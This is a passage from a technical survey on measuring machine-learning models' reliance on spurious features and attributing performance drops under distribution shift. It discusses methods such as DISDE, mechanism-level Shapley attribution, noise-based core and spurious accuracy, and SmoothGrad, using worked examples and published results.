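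They checked other explanations for the gap. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some patients might have had COVID-19 with no visible signs on their X-rays. Counting only the cases in which a radiologist had seen signs did not close the gap, and neither did using simpler models. They also swapped the markers that show the left or right side of the body between positive and negative X-rays. This changed the models' output significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size, so the effect did not come merely from editing the picture.

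A model can also pass a test at a new hospital while relying on a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could still recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in pictures from a new source. If more men than women have the disease in both places, sex remains a useful clue.

How researchers collect data seems to affect which shortcuts it contains. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used classifiers that each check a dataset for one kind of shortcut. The classifiers detected differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative X-rays in COVIDx, an early dataset compiled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets compiled by medical professionals. This method shows which shortcuts a model could learn from the data, but only among the properties that the researchers thought to check.

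### Texture against shape

The best-known test with conflicting texture and shape cues is from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018). The researchers used software that redraws one picture in the style of another to make images such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. A standard ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9% for this picture, and "cat" was not among its top three answers. People usually go by shape. The researchers concluded that convolutional networks (CNNs) trained on ImageNet are strongly biased towards texture.

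*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) disputes this conclusion. It points out that the "texture" in these pictures also carries colour and pieces of outline, and that it covers the background as well as the object, so the pictures contain more texture than shape. The people in the experiment answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

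Their main objection is that a forced choice measures which cue a model prefers, while reliance is about how much the model needs a cue. A model can always prefer a cue that it doesn't need. Suppose two columns, x₁ and x₂, both always equal the label, and a model answers with the sign of x₁ + 2x₂. If a tester makes the columns disagree, the model always follows x₂, so the conflict test finds a total preference for x₂. If the tester instead sets x₂ to zero, the model answers with the sign of x₁ and is still always right, so suppression finds no dependence on x₂.

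Both results are correct, and which one matters depends on what may go wrong. The model is safe if x₂ goes missing, but it is always wrong when x₂ contradicts the label, as the background does when a landbird stands in front of water. Suppressing x₂ doesn't reveal this failure. For a spurious feature, contradiction is usually the more important danger, so suppression can't replace a conflict test.

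Burgert and colleagues suppressed one cue at a time in 800 photographs and compared networks with 20 people, who saw each picture for a fifth of a second. To disrupt overall shape, they cut the picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces, and for local shape they used a 6 × 6 grid. A filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges reduced texture, and converting to grey removed colour. The table gives the share of the original accuracy that remained:

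| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, came closest to people. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the basic ResNet-50 relies mainly on local shape, because it lost far more accuracy when they disrupted local shape than when they reduced texture.

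That comparison is weaker than it looks because the two treatments were not equally strong. By Burgert and colleagues' measurements, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture in a picture, while shuffling a 6 × 6 grid left about 18% of the shape. A stronger filter might have lowered the network's score more. Shuffling also creates sharp edges between the pieces, which could confuse a network whatever it relies on. Newer models may score better partly because modern training methods often include similarly altered pictures.

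Comparing networks and people on the same altered pictures avoids the problem of unequal strength. Reducing texture lowered the basic ResNet-50's accuracy by about a fifth and people's by about 2%, so this network depends on texture more than people do. However, when Burgert and colleagues suppressed two cues at once, networks did best with only shape left, worse with only texture, and very badly with only colour. This supports their view that networks trained on everyday photographs rely most on shape.

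The two groups agree that texture bias is not built into the network architecture. Geirhos and colleagues got the same ResNet-50 architecture to favour shape by training it on ImageNet pictures redrawn in other styles. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s from scratch on medical and aerial pictures, and found that the networks trained on medical pictures relied more on colour, while those trained on aerial pictures relied more on texture. Many classes in aerial pictures, such as fields and residential areas, look like textures from above, so texture may well be a core feature for these labels.

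## Finding which part of a distribution shift lowered performance

When a model does worse at a new site, several things have usually changed at once. Suppose the bird model moves to a new reserve, where each kind of bird appears equally often on water and on land. The camera there is also worse, so the noise in c has a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1. Accuracy falls from 93.0% to 67.1%. A better camera would fix the noise, and new training pictures might fix the problem caused by the change in backgrounds, so it would help to know how much of the 25.9-point drop comes from each change.

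### Changes in inputs and changes in labels

The usual first step is to split the distribution of the data into two factors,

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X),

where X is the input and Y the label. P(X) is how often each input occurs, and P(Y | X) is how likely each label is for a given input. If a clinic starts to see older patients, P(X) changes. If an epidemic makes flu more likely among patients of the same age with the same symptoms, P(Y | X) changes.

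Changes in P(X) and changes in P(Y | X) call for different remedies, as Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) explain in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*. After a moderate change in P(X), it may be enough to retrain the model with more weight on the old examples that resemble the new ones. After a change in P(Y | X), the old labels may be misleading, and the model may need new labels or additional features.

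A broken spurious correlation can appear as either kind of change. If the pictures are sharp enough for anyone to name the bird, a landbird in front of a lake is a landbird at both sites, so P(Y | X) stays the same and only the mix of pictures changes. In the worked model, the view of the bird is blurred, so the background helps identify it. When c = 0 and the background is water, the chance of a waterbird is 90% at the old site but 50% at the new one, so P(Y | X) changes too.

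### Comparing the sites on inputs they share

Let R₀(x) be the model's average error on input x at the old site, and R₁(x) its average error on the same input at the new site. The difference between them shows the effect of a change in P(Y | X). But if nobody over 80 ever visited the old clinic, R₀ has no value for an 85-year-old. Cai and colleagues' method, DISDE (distribution shift decomposition), therefore compares the sites on a shared distribution of inputs, with density

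s(x) ∝ p₀(x) p₁(x) / (p₀(x) + p₁(x)),

where p₀ and p₁ are the densities at the old and new sites. An age group that makes up 20% of patients at both clinics gets a weight of 0.10, while one that makes up 39% at one clinic and 1% at the other gets about 0.01.

Writing E₀, E₁ and Eₛ for averages over the old, new and shared inputs, the increase in error is

E₁[R₁] − E₀[R₀] = (Eₛ[R₀] − E₀[R₀]) + Eₛ[R₁ − R₀] + (E₁[R₁] − Eₛ[R₁]).

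- **Harder shared inputs:** the first term is large if the inputs common to both sites were already difficult for the model at the old site.
- **Changed labels:** the second term compares the same inputs at both sites, so it measures the change in P(Y | X).
- **Unfamiliar inputs:** the third term is large if the model does badly on inputs that are common at the new site but rare or absent at the old one.

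The first and third terms both belong to P(X), and Cai and colleagues concede that the division between them can be somewhat arbitrary.

Neither site's data follows the shared distribution, so DISDE approximates it by reweighting real examples. It trains a second classifier to predict which site an input came from. When both sites supply equal numbers of examples, each example's weight is the classifier's estimated probability that its input came from the other site. An input that could only have come from one site therefore gets a weight near zero. The weighted average error on the old site's examples estimates Eₛ[R₀], and that on the new site's examples estimates Eₛ[R₁].

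To see how the result depends on which features are on record, keep the old camera and change only the backgrounds, which costs the bird model 19.1 points. DISDE also accepts recorded features that the model doesn't use, such as an expert's identification of the bird:

| Features on record | Points from changed inputs | Points from changes at the same inputs |
|---|---|---|
| c | 0 | 19.1 |
| c and s | about 4 | about 15 |
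| c, s and the expert's identification | 19.1 | 0 |

The model makes the same mistakes in every row. In the last row, the record already contains the right answer, so P(Y | X) cannot change.

### Employment and satellite pictures

Cai and colleagues tried DISDE on a model that predicts from US census data whether a person has a job. They trained it in West Virginia without the education column and applied it in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. Accuracy fell from 70% to 61%. DISDE attributed 0.78 points of the drop to harder shared inputs, 6.29 to changed labels and 1.35 to unfamiliar inputs, each with a standard error of about one point.

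The missing education column explains the large middle term. Of two people with the same recorded details, the one in Maryland is likely to have more education, which affects the chance of having a job. When Cai and colleagues retrained the model in West Virginia with education included, it reached 70% in Maryland. But DISDE did not identify education as the cause. Cai and colleagues knew what to put back because they had left it out themselves, and an analyst without that knowledge would have had to guess.

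Another test applied a model trained only on people aged 25 or under to the general population. DISDE correctly attributed almost none of the loss in accuracy (−0.01 points) to a change in labels, and it attributed 17.21 points to unfamiliar inputs. Training on more people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When young people were merely overrepresented in the training data, reweighting the existing examples raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

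With satellite pictures, Cai and colleagues used DISDE to find out why a remedy had failed. The networks classified land use, with training pictures from before 2013 and test pictures from 2016 onwards. One network had ordinary training. The other used DANN (domain-adversarial neural network), a method that makes a network's internal features look alike at both sites. For this analysis, X was each network's own internal features:

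| Training | Harder shared inputs | Changed labels | Unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.82 | −0.04 | 4.62 |
| DANN | 0.25 | 5.29 | 1.49 |

DANN reduced the change in inputs, but the total drop hardly changed (7.0 points instead of 7.4), because the same internal features now corresponded to different labels at the two sites. Both networks were given the same pictures, so the split depends on the features.

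### How often labels change in tables

Changes in P(Y | X) seem to be common in tabular data. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applied DISDE to census and traffic data. The study covers 169 pairs of training and test data in which accuracy fell by more than 8 points. In 87.2% of these pairs, changes in P(Y | X) accounted for more than half of the drop, although the paper's introduction puts the share at 80%. For example, an income model trained on data from California lost 10.3 points of accuracy in Puerto Rico, and 89% of that loss came from changes in P(Y | X).

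Liu and colleagues suspect that missing features are the reason. A table of incomes leaves out much of the local economy, whereas a photograph usually contains what a person needs to label it. Their 169 pairs come from only seven settings in five datasets, so the percentage may not hold for tables in general. But a revised version from August 2025, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* by Wang, Liu and colleagues, covers eight datasets and reaches the same conclusion.

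This makes it risky to assume that P(Y | X) stays fixed. *TRACE* (2026), which explains why a new model does better or worse than its predecessor on the old site's data, makes that assumption throughout. The assumption may be reasonable for sharp photographs, but Liu and colleagues' evidence suggests it would often fail for tabular data.

### Dividing the drop among mechanisms

The split into P(X) and P(Y | X) has no separate place for the link between a bird and its background. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, use a finer division based on a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. Each variable has a mechanism, which is its distribution given its direct causes, and the distribution of the data is the product of all the mechanisms. In the bird model, arrows run from the label to the view of the bird and to the background, so

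P(y, c, s) = P(y) × P(c | y) × P(s | y).

A broken spurious correlation is a change in the last factor alone, and a poorer camera is a change in the middle one.

The next step is to work out how the model would do if only some of the mechanisms changed. No real site has this mixture of old and new mechanisms, so Zhang and colleagues reweight the old examples. The weight of an example is the product, over the changed mechanisms, of

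probability at the new site / probability at the old site.

If only the backgrounds change, each picture of a landbird on water gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each picture of a landbird on land gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. The weighted accuracy is 73.9%, which is the accuracy the model would have at a site where only the backgrounds had changed. In real data, these ratios are unknown, so Zhang and colleagues estimate them with classifiers that distinguish the two sites.

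The costs of separate changes often don't add up to the cost of making them together. Say that changing mechanism A alone costs 4 points, changing B alone costs 10, and changing both costs 20. The Shapley value averages over the two orders in which the changes could happen:

| Order | Points for A | Points for B |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 4 | 16 |
| B first, then A | 10 | 10 |
| Average | 7 | 13 |

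A method that considers causes in a fixed order would use only one of the first two rows. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) describes such a method for credit-risk models. The method first checks whether a change in the make-up of the borrowers explains a fall in performance, then whether covariate shift (a change in P(X)) does, and attributes whatever remains to degradation of the model itself. That remainder would also include the effect of anything the lender failed to record.

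At the new reserve, the backgrounds alone would lower performance by 19.1 points and the camera alone by 12.2, but together they lower it by 25.9. The Shapley value attributes 16.4 points of this drop to the backgrounds and 9.5 to the camera. Fixing only one of the two problems would recover less than its Shapley share. Restoring the old mix of backgrounds would recover 13.7 points with the poor camera still in place, and replacing only the camera would recover 6.8.

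Zhang and colleagues applied the method to a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. They trained it on data from four hospitals in the American Midwest, removing older patients to create a shift with a known cause, and tested it on 250 patients from four hospitals in the South. They measured performance by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. The score was 0.0366 higher in the South, and the method attributed 0.0108 of this, or 29.5%, to the age distribution. Adding older patients to the training data reduced the gap by 36.6%. The researchers knew that age was a cause, but they had no such check on the other 70% of the gap.

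Their experiment with coloured handwritten digits is closer to the search for spurious features. In training, a digit's colour usually matched its label. The researchers changed only this link, P(colour | label), and compared an ordinary network with one trained by group DRO. The method attributed all of the ordinary network's loss of accuracy to the changed link, but attributed almost no loss to it for the group DRO network. Both networks faced the same shift, so the difference is good evidence that only the ordinary network relied heavily on colour. An attribution of zero is less informative on its own, because any mechanism that stays the same gets zero, however much the model relies on it.

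### Scanners and annotators

In December 2025, Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues, in *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*, extended this approach to segmentation, in which a model outlines a region of an image instead of giving one label. Their models outlined multiple sclerosis lesions in brain scans of 53 patients from four centres, and seven experts had drawn outlines to compare them with. A model may do worse at a new centre because the scanner is different or because the experts there draw lesions differently. The table gives the average loss attributed to each, measured by the Dice score, which is higher when two outlines overlap more:

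| Experiment | Scanner | Annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Train on one annotator, test on the others | 1.6% ± 7.1% | 7.4% ± 8.9% |
| Train on three centres, test on the fourth | 6.5% ± 9.1% | 2.6% ± 5.8% |

On average, the larger share went to whichever factor the experiment was designed to change, which is encouraging. But every spread is larger than its average, so the result for a single pair of annotators could easily be the opposite. Gordaliza and colleagues suggest that the scanner gets a share in the first experiment because different annotators may have outlined different patients. They have not yet tested the method on artificial data with known causes.

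### What these methods assume

DISDE works only if some inputs occur at both sites. Zhang and colleagues' method requires that every value a mechanism can produce at the new site could also have occurred at the old one. Medical images may not meet either condition, since networks can recognise the hospital from most parts of an X-ray. If a site classifier were always right, every image would get a weight of zero, and if it were nearly always right, the result would depend on a few unusual images. Using a network's internal features instead of pixels may restore the overlap, but the split of the performance drop then depends on those features, as it did for the satellite images.

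Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that without overlap, the usual measure of a change in P(Y | X) has no definite value, because any labels are possible where one site has no inputs. They instead match inputs at the old site with nearby inputs at the new one and compare the labels of the matched inputs. The matching uses optimal transport, which finds the way to turn one distribution into another with the least total movement. This produces a number even when the sites share no inputs, but the number depends on how one measures the distance between two inputs. Chen and Xia use it to calculate an upper limit on the error at the new site, so it doesn't divide up the observed drop in performance.

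All of these methods need labels from the new site, and those labels must mean the same thing as the old ones. If radiologists at the new hospital count doubtful cases as pneumonia, P(Y | X) changes even if the patients and their X-rays are identical.

The causal graph also has to be right, and data alone generally can't establish the direction of its arrows. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which a rule predicts Y from X and its error grows by the same amount in two cases. If X causes Y and the average of X has shifted, the whole increase is due to the shift in X. If Y causes X and the average of Y has shifted, the whole increase is due to the shift in Y.

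An incorrect graph can completely hide a spurious correlation. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the correct graph for the coloured digits with separate distributions for image, colour and label, colour received no share of the performance drop, because each colour was as common as before and only its link with the labels had changed.

Some methods need less causal knowledge. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024) divides both the P(X) part and the P(Y | X) part among individual variables without a causal graph. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) first tests whether performance has fallen sharply in any sizeable subgroup, because an average can hide such a fall. In the bird model, for example, the 19.1 points lost through the backgrounds all come from the 47.7% of pictures in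 which c lies between −1 and +1. Accuracy on these falls from 90% to 50%, while accuracy on the rest doesn't change.

If the test finds such a subgroup, the method looks for a few variables that could explain the loss. It keeps every explanation that the data do not rule out, so a small sample may leave many.

### When the spurious feature is unrecorded

Few photo datasets record the background of each image. Without that record, P(s | y) can't be a separate mechanism, and its effect is attributed to another one. Zhang and colleagues ran into this limit with Camelyon17, a set of microscope images of tissue, some with tumours, from five hospitals. Their graph had only two variables, the image and the label, and the method attributed most of the drop in performance between hospitals to P(X). That result doesn't show whether the model wrongly relied on the colour of the stain or the tumours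 were harder to recognise.

When only c is recorded for the bird model, P(c) and P(y | c) are the same at the two sites, yet accuracy falls by 19.1 points. An analyst would know that something unrecorded had changed, but not what. New labelling rules could produce the same pattern.

Researchers can record a suspected feature and repeat the analysis with it included, as Cai and colleagues did with education. If the changed-labels term shrinks, the feature helps explain why the same inputs now go with different labels. But this doesn't show that the original model relied on the feature. The West Virginia model lost accuracy because of differences in education, although education was not one of its inputs.

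## Adding noise to inputs

Adding noise requires only one set of pictures, unlike explaining a drop in performance between two sites, which requires data from both. A tester adds random static to one region, such as the water behind a bird, and measures how far the model's accuracy falls. The water is still there but harder to see, so the tester doesn't have to decide what should replace it.

### Noise on one region at a time

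The tester first has to know where the feature is in each picture. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, located features in 232 ImageNet classes without asking anyone to draw outlines. They used a ResNet-50 with adversarial training, which means training on pictures altered to mislead the network. Single neurons near the output of such a network often respond to something a person can recognise, such as water or tree branches. The procedure has four steps:

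1. For each class, pick the five neurons that contribute most to the network's score for that class.
2. Show workers the pictures that activate each neuron most, and let them vote on whether the highlighted feature is core or spurious.
3. For each neuron, collect the 65 pictures of the class that activate it most.
4. Use the map of where the neuron is active as a mask m, with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel.

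The workers judged 160 of the 1,160 features spurious, including all five for the classes space bar, miniskirt and seat belt. The noisy version of a picture x is

x + σ(z × m),

where z is a fresh draw from the standard normal distribution for each pixel and σ sets the strength. Pixels where m is close to 1 get the full noise, and pixels where it is close to 0 hardly change. Singla and Feizi mostly used σ = 0.25, which leaves the content recognisable. They chose noise over black patches partly to avoid off-distribution inputs.

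Their clearest example is the class "drake", a male duck. An ordinary ResNet-50 classified 95.4% of the pictures correctly. Noise on any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 points, while noise on any of the core regions, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6 points. Singla and Feizi conclude that the network relies mostly on spurious features for this class.

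Each of these drops comes from only 65 pictures, chosen because the feature is prominent in them, so the network may rely less on water in drake pictures generally. The feature's size could also affect the drop, since a stretch of water receives more noise in total than a head does. Singla and Feizi repeated the test with similar total amounts of noise and found similar trends.

### Core accuracy, spurious accuracy and their ratio

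Singla and colleagues extended the dataset to all 1,000 classes in 2022 and revised two measures from the earlier work:

- **Core accuracy** is the accuracy with noise everywhere outside the core region.
- **Spurious accuracy** is the accuracy with noise on the core region.

Core accuracy is the model's accuracy when the core part of the picture stays clean, and spurious accuracy is its accuracy when the spurious part does. A model that relies on core features should have high core accuracy and low spurious accuracy. The earlier version measured the two accuracies on different pictures, because few pictures had a mask for a spurious feature. The revised version uses only pictures with a core mask and counts everything outside the mask as spurious.

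The gap between the two accuracies is a poor way to compare models, because a model that noise hardly affects will have a small gap whatever it relies on. Singla and colleagues therefore divide the gap by the largest one possible. With C for core accuracy, S for spurious accuracy and a for their average, the Relative Core Sensitivity is

RCS = (C − S) / (2 × min(a, 1 − a)).

The denominator is the largest gap possible for a given a, since accuracy lies between 0 and 1. If a is above one half, the gap is largest when C = 1 and S = 2a − 1, which gives 2(1 − a). If a is below one half, the gap is largest when S = 0, which gives 2a. RCS therefore runs from −1 to 1, and higher values are meant to indicate more reliance on core features.

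Two models with the same 20-point gap can therefore score differently:

| Core accuracy | Spurious accuracy | Average | Largest possible gap | RCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 70% | 60 points | 0.33 |
| 55% | 35% | 45% | 90 points | 0.22 |

### The worked model with noise

Add noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the background s, so that the bird model answers with the sign of c + s + noise. The view of the bird, c, already contains noise of the same size. Variances of independent noise add up, so the total has a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. When the background agrees with the bird, the model is now right with probability 92.1% instead of 97.7%. When it disagrees, the model is still right half of the time:

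0.9 × 92.1% + 0.1 × 50% = 87.9%.

Adding the noise to c produces exactly the same sum, so the accuracy is again 87.9%. Noise on either feature costs 5.0 points because the model gives both the same weight. Two other rules show what happens when the weights differ:

| Rule | No noise | Noise on the background (core accuracy) | Noise on the bird (spurious accuracy) | RCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of c + s | 93.0% | 87.9% | 87.9% | 0 |
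| Sign of c + 1.1s | 93.0% | 87.6% | 88.5% | −0.04 |
| Sign of c | 84.1% | 84.1% | 76.0% | 0.20 |

The scores put the rules in the right order, but the last rule scores only 0.20 even though it ignores the background completely. Its core accuracy can't exceed the 84.1% it achieves on clean pictures. The formula lowers its score because it allows for a core accuracy of 100%, which would make the gap larger.

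This rule's score also depends on the strength of the noise. It is 0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.5 and 0.41 with a standard deviation of 3, although the rule ignores the background in both cases. Filtering out most of the noise has the same effect as testing with weaker noise, so a network that does this can get a low RCS without relying on spurious features. Dividing by the largest possible gap therefore does not fully correct for general robustness to noise.

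Strong noise on a feature can also reduce accuracy more than removing the feature does. The c + s model is right 71.3% of the time when noise with a standard deviation of 3 is added to the background, compared with 84.1% when the background is set to zero. The noise often affects the prediction more than the bird does, an example of what Li and Janson call spoofing.

The effect of noise also depends on the units. Suppose someone records the background as +10 or −10 and the model divides it by ten before adding it. The model gives the same answers, but noise with a standard deviation of 1 on the background now causes a drop of only 0.05 points. In a table, the noise for each column should therefore be proportional to that column's spread.

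### Comparing 42 networks

Singla and colleagues measured RCS for 42 pretrained networks, with σ = 0.25. The average was 0.23 for transformers and 0.41 for convolutional networks, so they concluded that transformers are more sensitive to spurious features. Accuracy on clean pictures was a poor predictor of this sensitivity. EfficientNet-B4 and Inception-V4 were within 0.4 points of each other on clean pictures, but their core accuracies differed by 9.2 points.

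The results for individual networks make the conclusion about transformers less certain:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Core accuracy | Spurious accuracy | RCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 92.2% | 84.5% | 57.6% | 0.46 |
| ConViT-B/16 (transformer) | 94.8% | 93.8% | 91.1% | 0.18 |
| ViT-T/16 (transformer) | 61.1% | 36.8% | 11.7% | 0.52 |

Noise outside the core region lowered ConViT's accuracy by 1.0 point and ResNet-50's by 7.7 points, yet ConViT has the lower RCS. Noise hardly affected ConViT anywhere, so this test provides little evidence of what it relies on. The least robust transformer, ViT-T/16, scored higher than most convolutional networks.

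The strength of the noise may also affect the comparison. RCS adapts a measure from *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, 2022). That study compared noise on the object with noise on the background in RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 pictures in ten classes, with objects outlined by hand. It used seven noise levels, with σ from 0.12 to 0.82 on pixel values between 0 and 1. As the noise got stronger, transformers' scores rose while ResNets' scores stayed mostly stable. At low levels, transformers sometimes scored lower than ResNets, so a ranking at one level may not hold at another.

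Moayeri and colleagues suggest that transformers shift their attention to the object when a picture is badly corrupted. They may be right, but the worked model shows that a score like theirs can rise with the noise even if the model's rule stays the same.

Both studies found lower scores for ResNets with adversarial training, which is surprising because this training is supposed to make networks more reliable. In Singla and colleagues' study, the average score fell from 0.44 to 0.38. The drop came entirely from the stronger of two versions, which averaged 0.31, while the milder one averaged 0.45. Moayeri and colleagues found that the strength of the training made little difference.

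The type of object also matters. For pictures of ships, noise on the background was often more harmful than noise on the object across the networks in RIVAL10. Moayeri and colleagues also mapped the regions that seemed to matter most to each network. On average, these maps overlapped with the objects about equally well for all networks, so they didn't show the differences between networks that the noise had revealed.

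### Training with noise outside the core region

If noise can measure reliance on spurious regions, it may also reduce it. Singla and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on pictures with noise outside the core region, so that the surroundings became a less useful guide to the label. With noise in every picture, the networks adapted too closely to the noise and did worse on clean ones, so the researchers left it out of about half of the training batches. A second method, saliency regularisation, penalised the network if small changes outside the core region affected its error. The averages over four runs were:

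| Training | Clean accuracy | Core accuracy | Spurious accuracy | RCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.4% | 52.0% | 12.1% | 0.62 |
| Noise outside the core region | 73.7% | 59.2% | 11.5% | 0.69 |
| Saliency regularisation | 75.1% | 54.4% | 12.4% | 0.63 |
| Both | 75.0% | 63.9% | 9.0% | 0.76 |

Together, the two methods raised core accuracy by 11.8 points without lowering clean accuracy. The gain from noise alone is less certain, because core accuracy varied by about 6 points between runs. The test also used the same kind of noise as the training, so part of the gain may come from the model getting used to noisy backgrounds rather than relying less on the background. A test on noise-free images of birds with misleading backgrounds would distinguish these two explanations.

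### Newer measurements

These networks date from 2022 or earlier. More recent studies have used other ways of disturbing a region. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, deleted one of a picture's 196 patches at a time, which avoids the missingness bias that a fill can cause. They measured how much each deletion lowered the network's confidence in the right class, and computed

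average effect of patches outside the object's box / average effect of patches inside it.

A ratio above 1 means that the surroundings matter more per patch than the object. The researchers compared three ViT-B/16 transformers that were trained differently. On pictures that all three classified correctly, the average ratio was 0.54 after ordinary training with labels, 0.33 for DINO and 0.61 for MAE. DINO and MAE are methods for training on pictures without labels, and in MAE the network learns by reconstructing missing patches. Since all three networks had the same architecture, the low average for transformers in the 42-network study may partly reflect how people train them.

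The boxes only roughly mark what is core. In one picture of a rapeseed field, the box contained just a few of the plants, so the rest of the crop counted as surroundings. Kang and colleagues also had exact outlines for 12,419 pictures, and using these instead of the boxes usually changed the ratio by less than 0.05.

Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, studied six multimodal models, including Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B. Zhang blurred the part of each picture that the question was about and measured how much the model's next-word probabilities changed. They hardly changed for 40–97% of the questions, depending on the model and the benchmark. When Zhang blurred the whole picture for one of the models, they hardly changed for only about 6% of the questions.

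Zhang then examined 83 questions on which Qwen3-VL-8B had hardly reacted to the blur. Given the output of each model's image-processing part, a simple classifier could tell blurred pictures from clean ones 72–79% of the time, but the models' most likely next word changed for only 2–11% of the questions. Zhang concludes that information about the change reaches the models but does not affect their answers.

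Some of these cases have a more innocent explanation. A dog in a blurred image may still be recognisable, so a model that detects the blur need not change its answer to whether there is a dog. The choice of questions also guaranteed a small change for Qwen3-VL-8B, though not for the other five models.

Insensitivity to blur can go with more errors or fewer, depending on the benchmark. On POPE, which asks whether objects are present, Qwen3-VL-8B was wrong on 10.5% of the fifth of questions where blur had the least effect and on none of the fifth where it had the most. On MMVP, which tests basic visual distinctions, the error rates were 15% where blur had the least effect and 25% where it had the most.

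### Noise in the training data

Comparing clean and noisy pictures tests a finished model. In *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2021) instead added noise to the training data and trained new models. They proposed that noise on causal features should lower accuracy on both familiar and new kinds of data, while noise on non-causal features should lead to relatively better results on new kinds. Causal features roughly correspond to core features; in a film review, they are the words that bear on its verdict, such as "awful".

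The idea comes from a small linear model. A hidden cause z affects two features, x₁ and x₂, but only x₁ affects the outcome y:

x₁ = z + noise, x₂ = z + noise, y = x₁ + noise.

Let z and each noise term have a variance of 1. Linear regression then gives the following weights, depending on which features someone measures with additional noise, also of variance 1:

| Additional noise | Weight of x₁ | Weight of x₂ |
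|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| On x₁ | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| On both | 0.625 | 0.125 |

When x₁ is noisy, the regression starts to use x₂, because x₂ contains information about z that helps reconstruct the true x₁. Adding noise to x₂ as well moves some of the weight back to x₁. Kaushik and colleagues argue that a network trained on limited data never represents the causal features perfectly, so it is much like a regression with a noisy x₁.

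They tested the idea on 1,700 film reviews from IMDb. People had edited each review just enough to reverse its verdict, and the words they changed counted as causal. Kaushik and colleagues replaced either these words or all the others with random words, trained classifiers on the result and tested them on film reviews and on Yelp reviews of businesses. The table gives the change in accuracy, in points, for two of the classifiers they trained, BERT and a support vector machine (SVM), which is an older and simpler type:

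| Classifier | Words replaced in training | Film reviews | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | Causal | −11 | −28.7 |
| SVM | All others | −10 | +1.5 |
| BERT | Causal | −18.4 | −31.4 |
| BERT | All others | −16.1 | −13.6 |

The causal words are a minority in these reviews, so replacing the other words changes far more text. Yet doing so reduced accuracy on Yelp much less than replacing the causal words did, which is good evidence for the hypothesis. BERT's accuracy on Yelp still fell by 13.6 points, however, so the benefit is only relative.

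In natural language inference, noise on the causal words also lowered accuracy more than noise on the other words. On sentence pairs from a new source, MNLI, BERT's accuracy fell from 75.6% to 53.3% with noise on the causal words, and to 70.8% with noise on the others. This is weaker evidence, because Kaushik and colleagues had selected pairs with at least ten causal words, and many of these pairs contained more causal words than other words.

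The pattern did not appear when an automatic attribution method chose the "causal" words. Kaushik and colleagues suggest using this to test whether such a method has found the causal words, though they call the test speculative. The test can also fail through no fault of the method if a spurious correlation still holds in the new data. For example, a link between genre and verdict in book reviews may disappear in reviews of kitchen appliances but persist in reviews of audiobooks.

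### Small noise and the gradient

Noise can also be very small and affect a single number in the input, such as the brightness of one pixel. Let f be the model's score for a class and gᵢ its gradient for feature i, which is the rate at which f changes as that feature changes. If the noise δ has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of σ, the score changes by about gᵢδ, so

average squared change in f ≈ σ²gᵢ².

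When the noise is small, dividing the mean squared change in the output by σ² gives approximately the squared gradient. For example, the gradient of f(x) = x³ at x = 1 is 3, so its square is 9. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives 9.5, but noise with a standard deviation of 1 gives 69, because the curve bends too much over that distance. In the bird model, the gradient of the score c + s is 1 for both features, which also explains why equal noise does equal harm.

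The gradient can be zero for a feature that matters a lot. Suppose the score equals x but is capped at 1. At x = 5, adding a little noise doesn't change the score, but setting x to zero lowers it from 1 to 0.

Maps that colour each pixel by its gradient are a common way to show what an image classifier responds to, but they tend to look speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found a possible reason. As they changed a picture so slightly that a person would not notice, the gradient for a single pixel fluctuated strongly. Their method, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient over n noisy copies of the picture:

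SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × Σ gradient of f at (x + noise).

"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" recommends noise of 10–20% of the range of pixel values and reports little visible improvement beyond 50 noisy copies of the image. The noise is meant to average out local fluctuations in the gradient, not to damage the picture.

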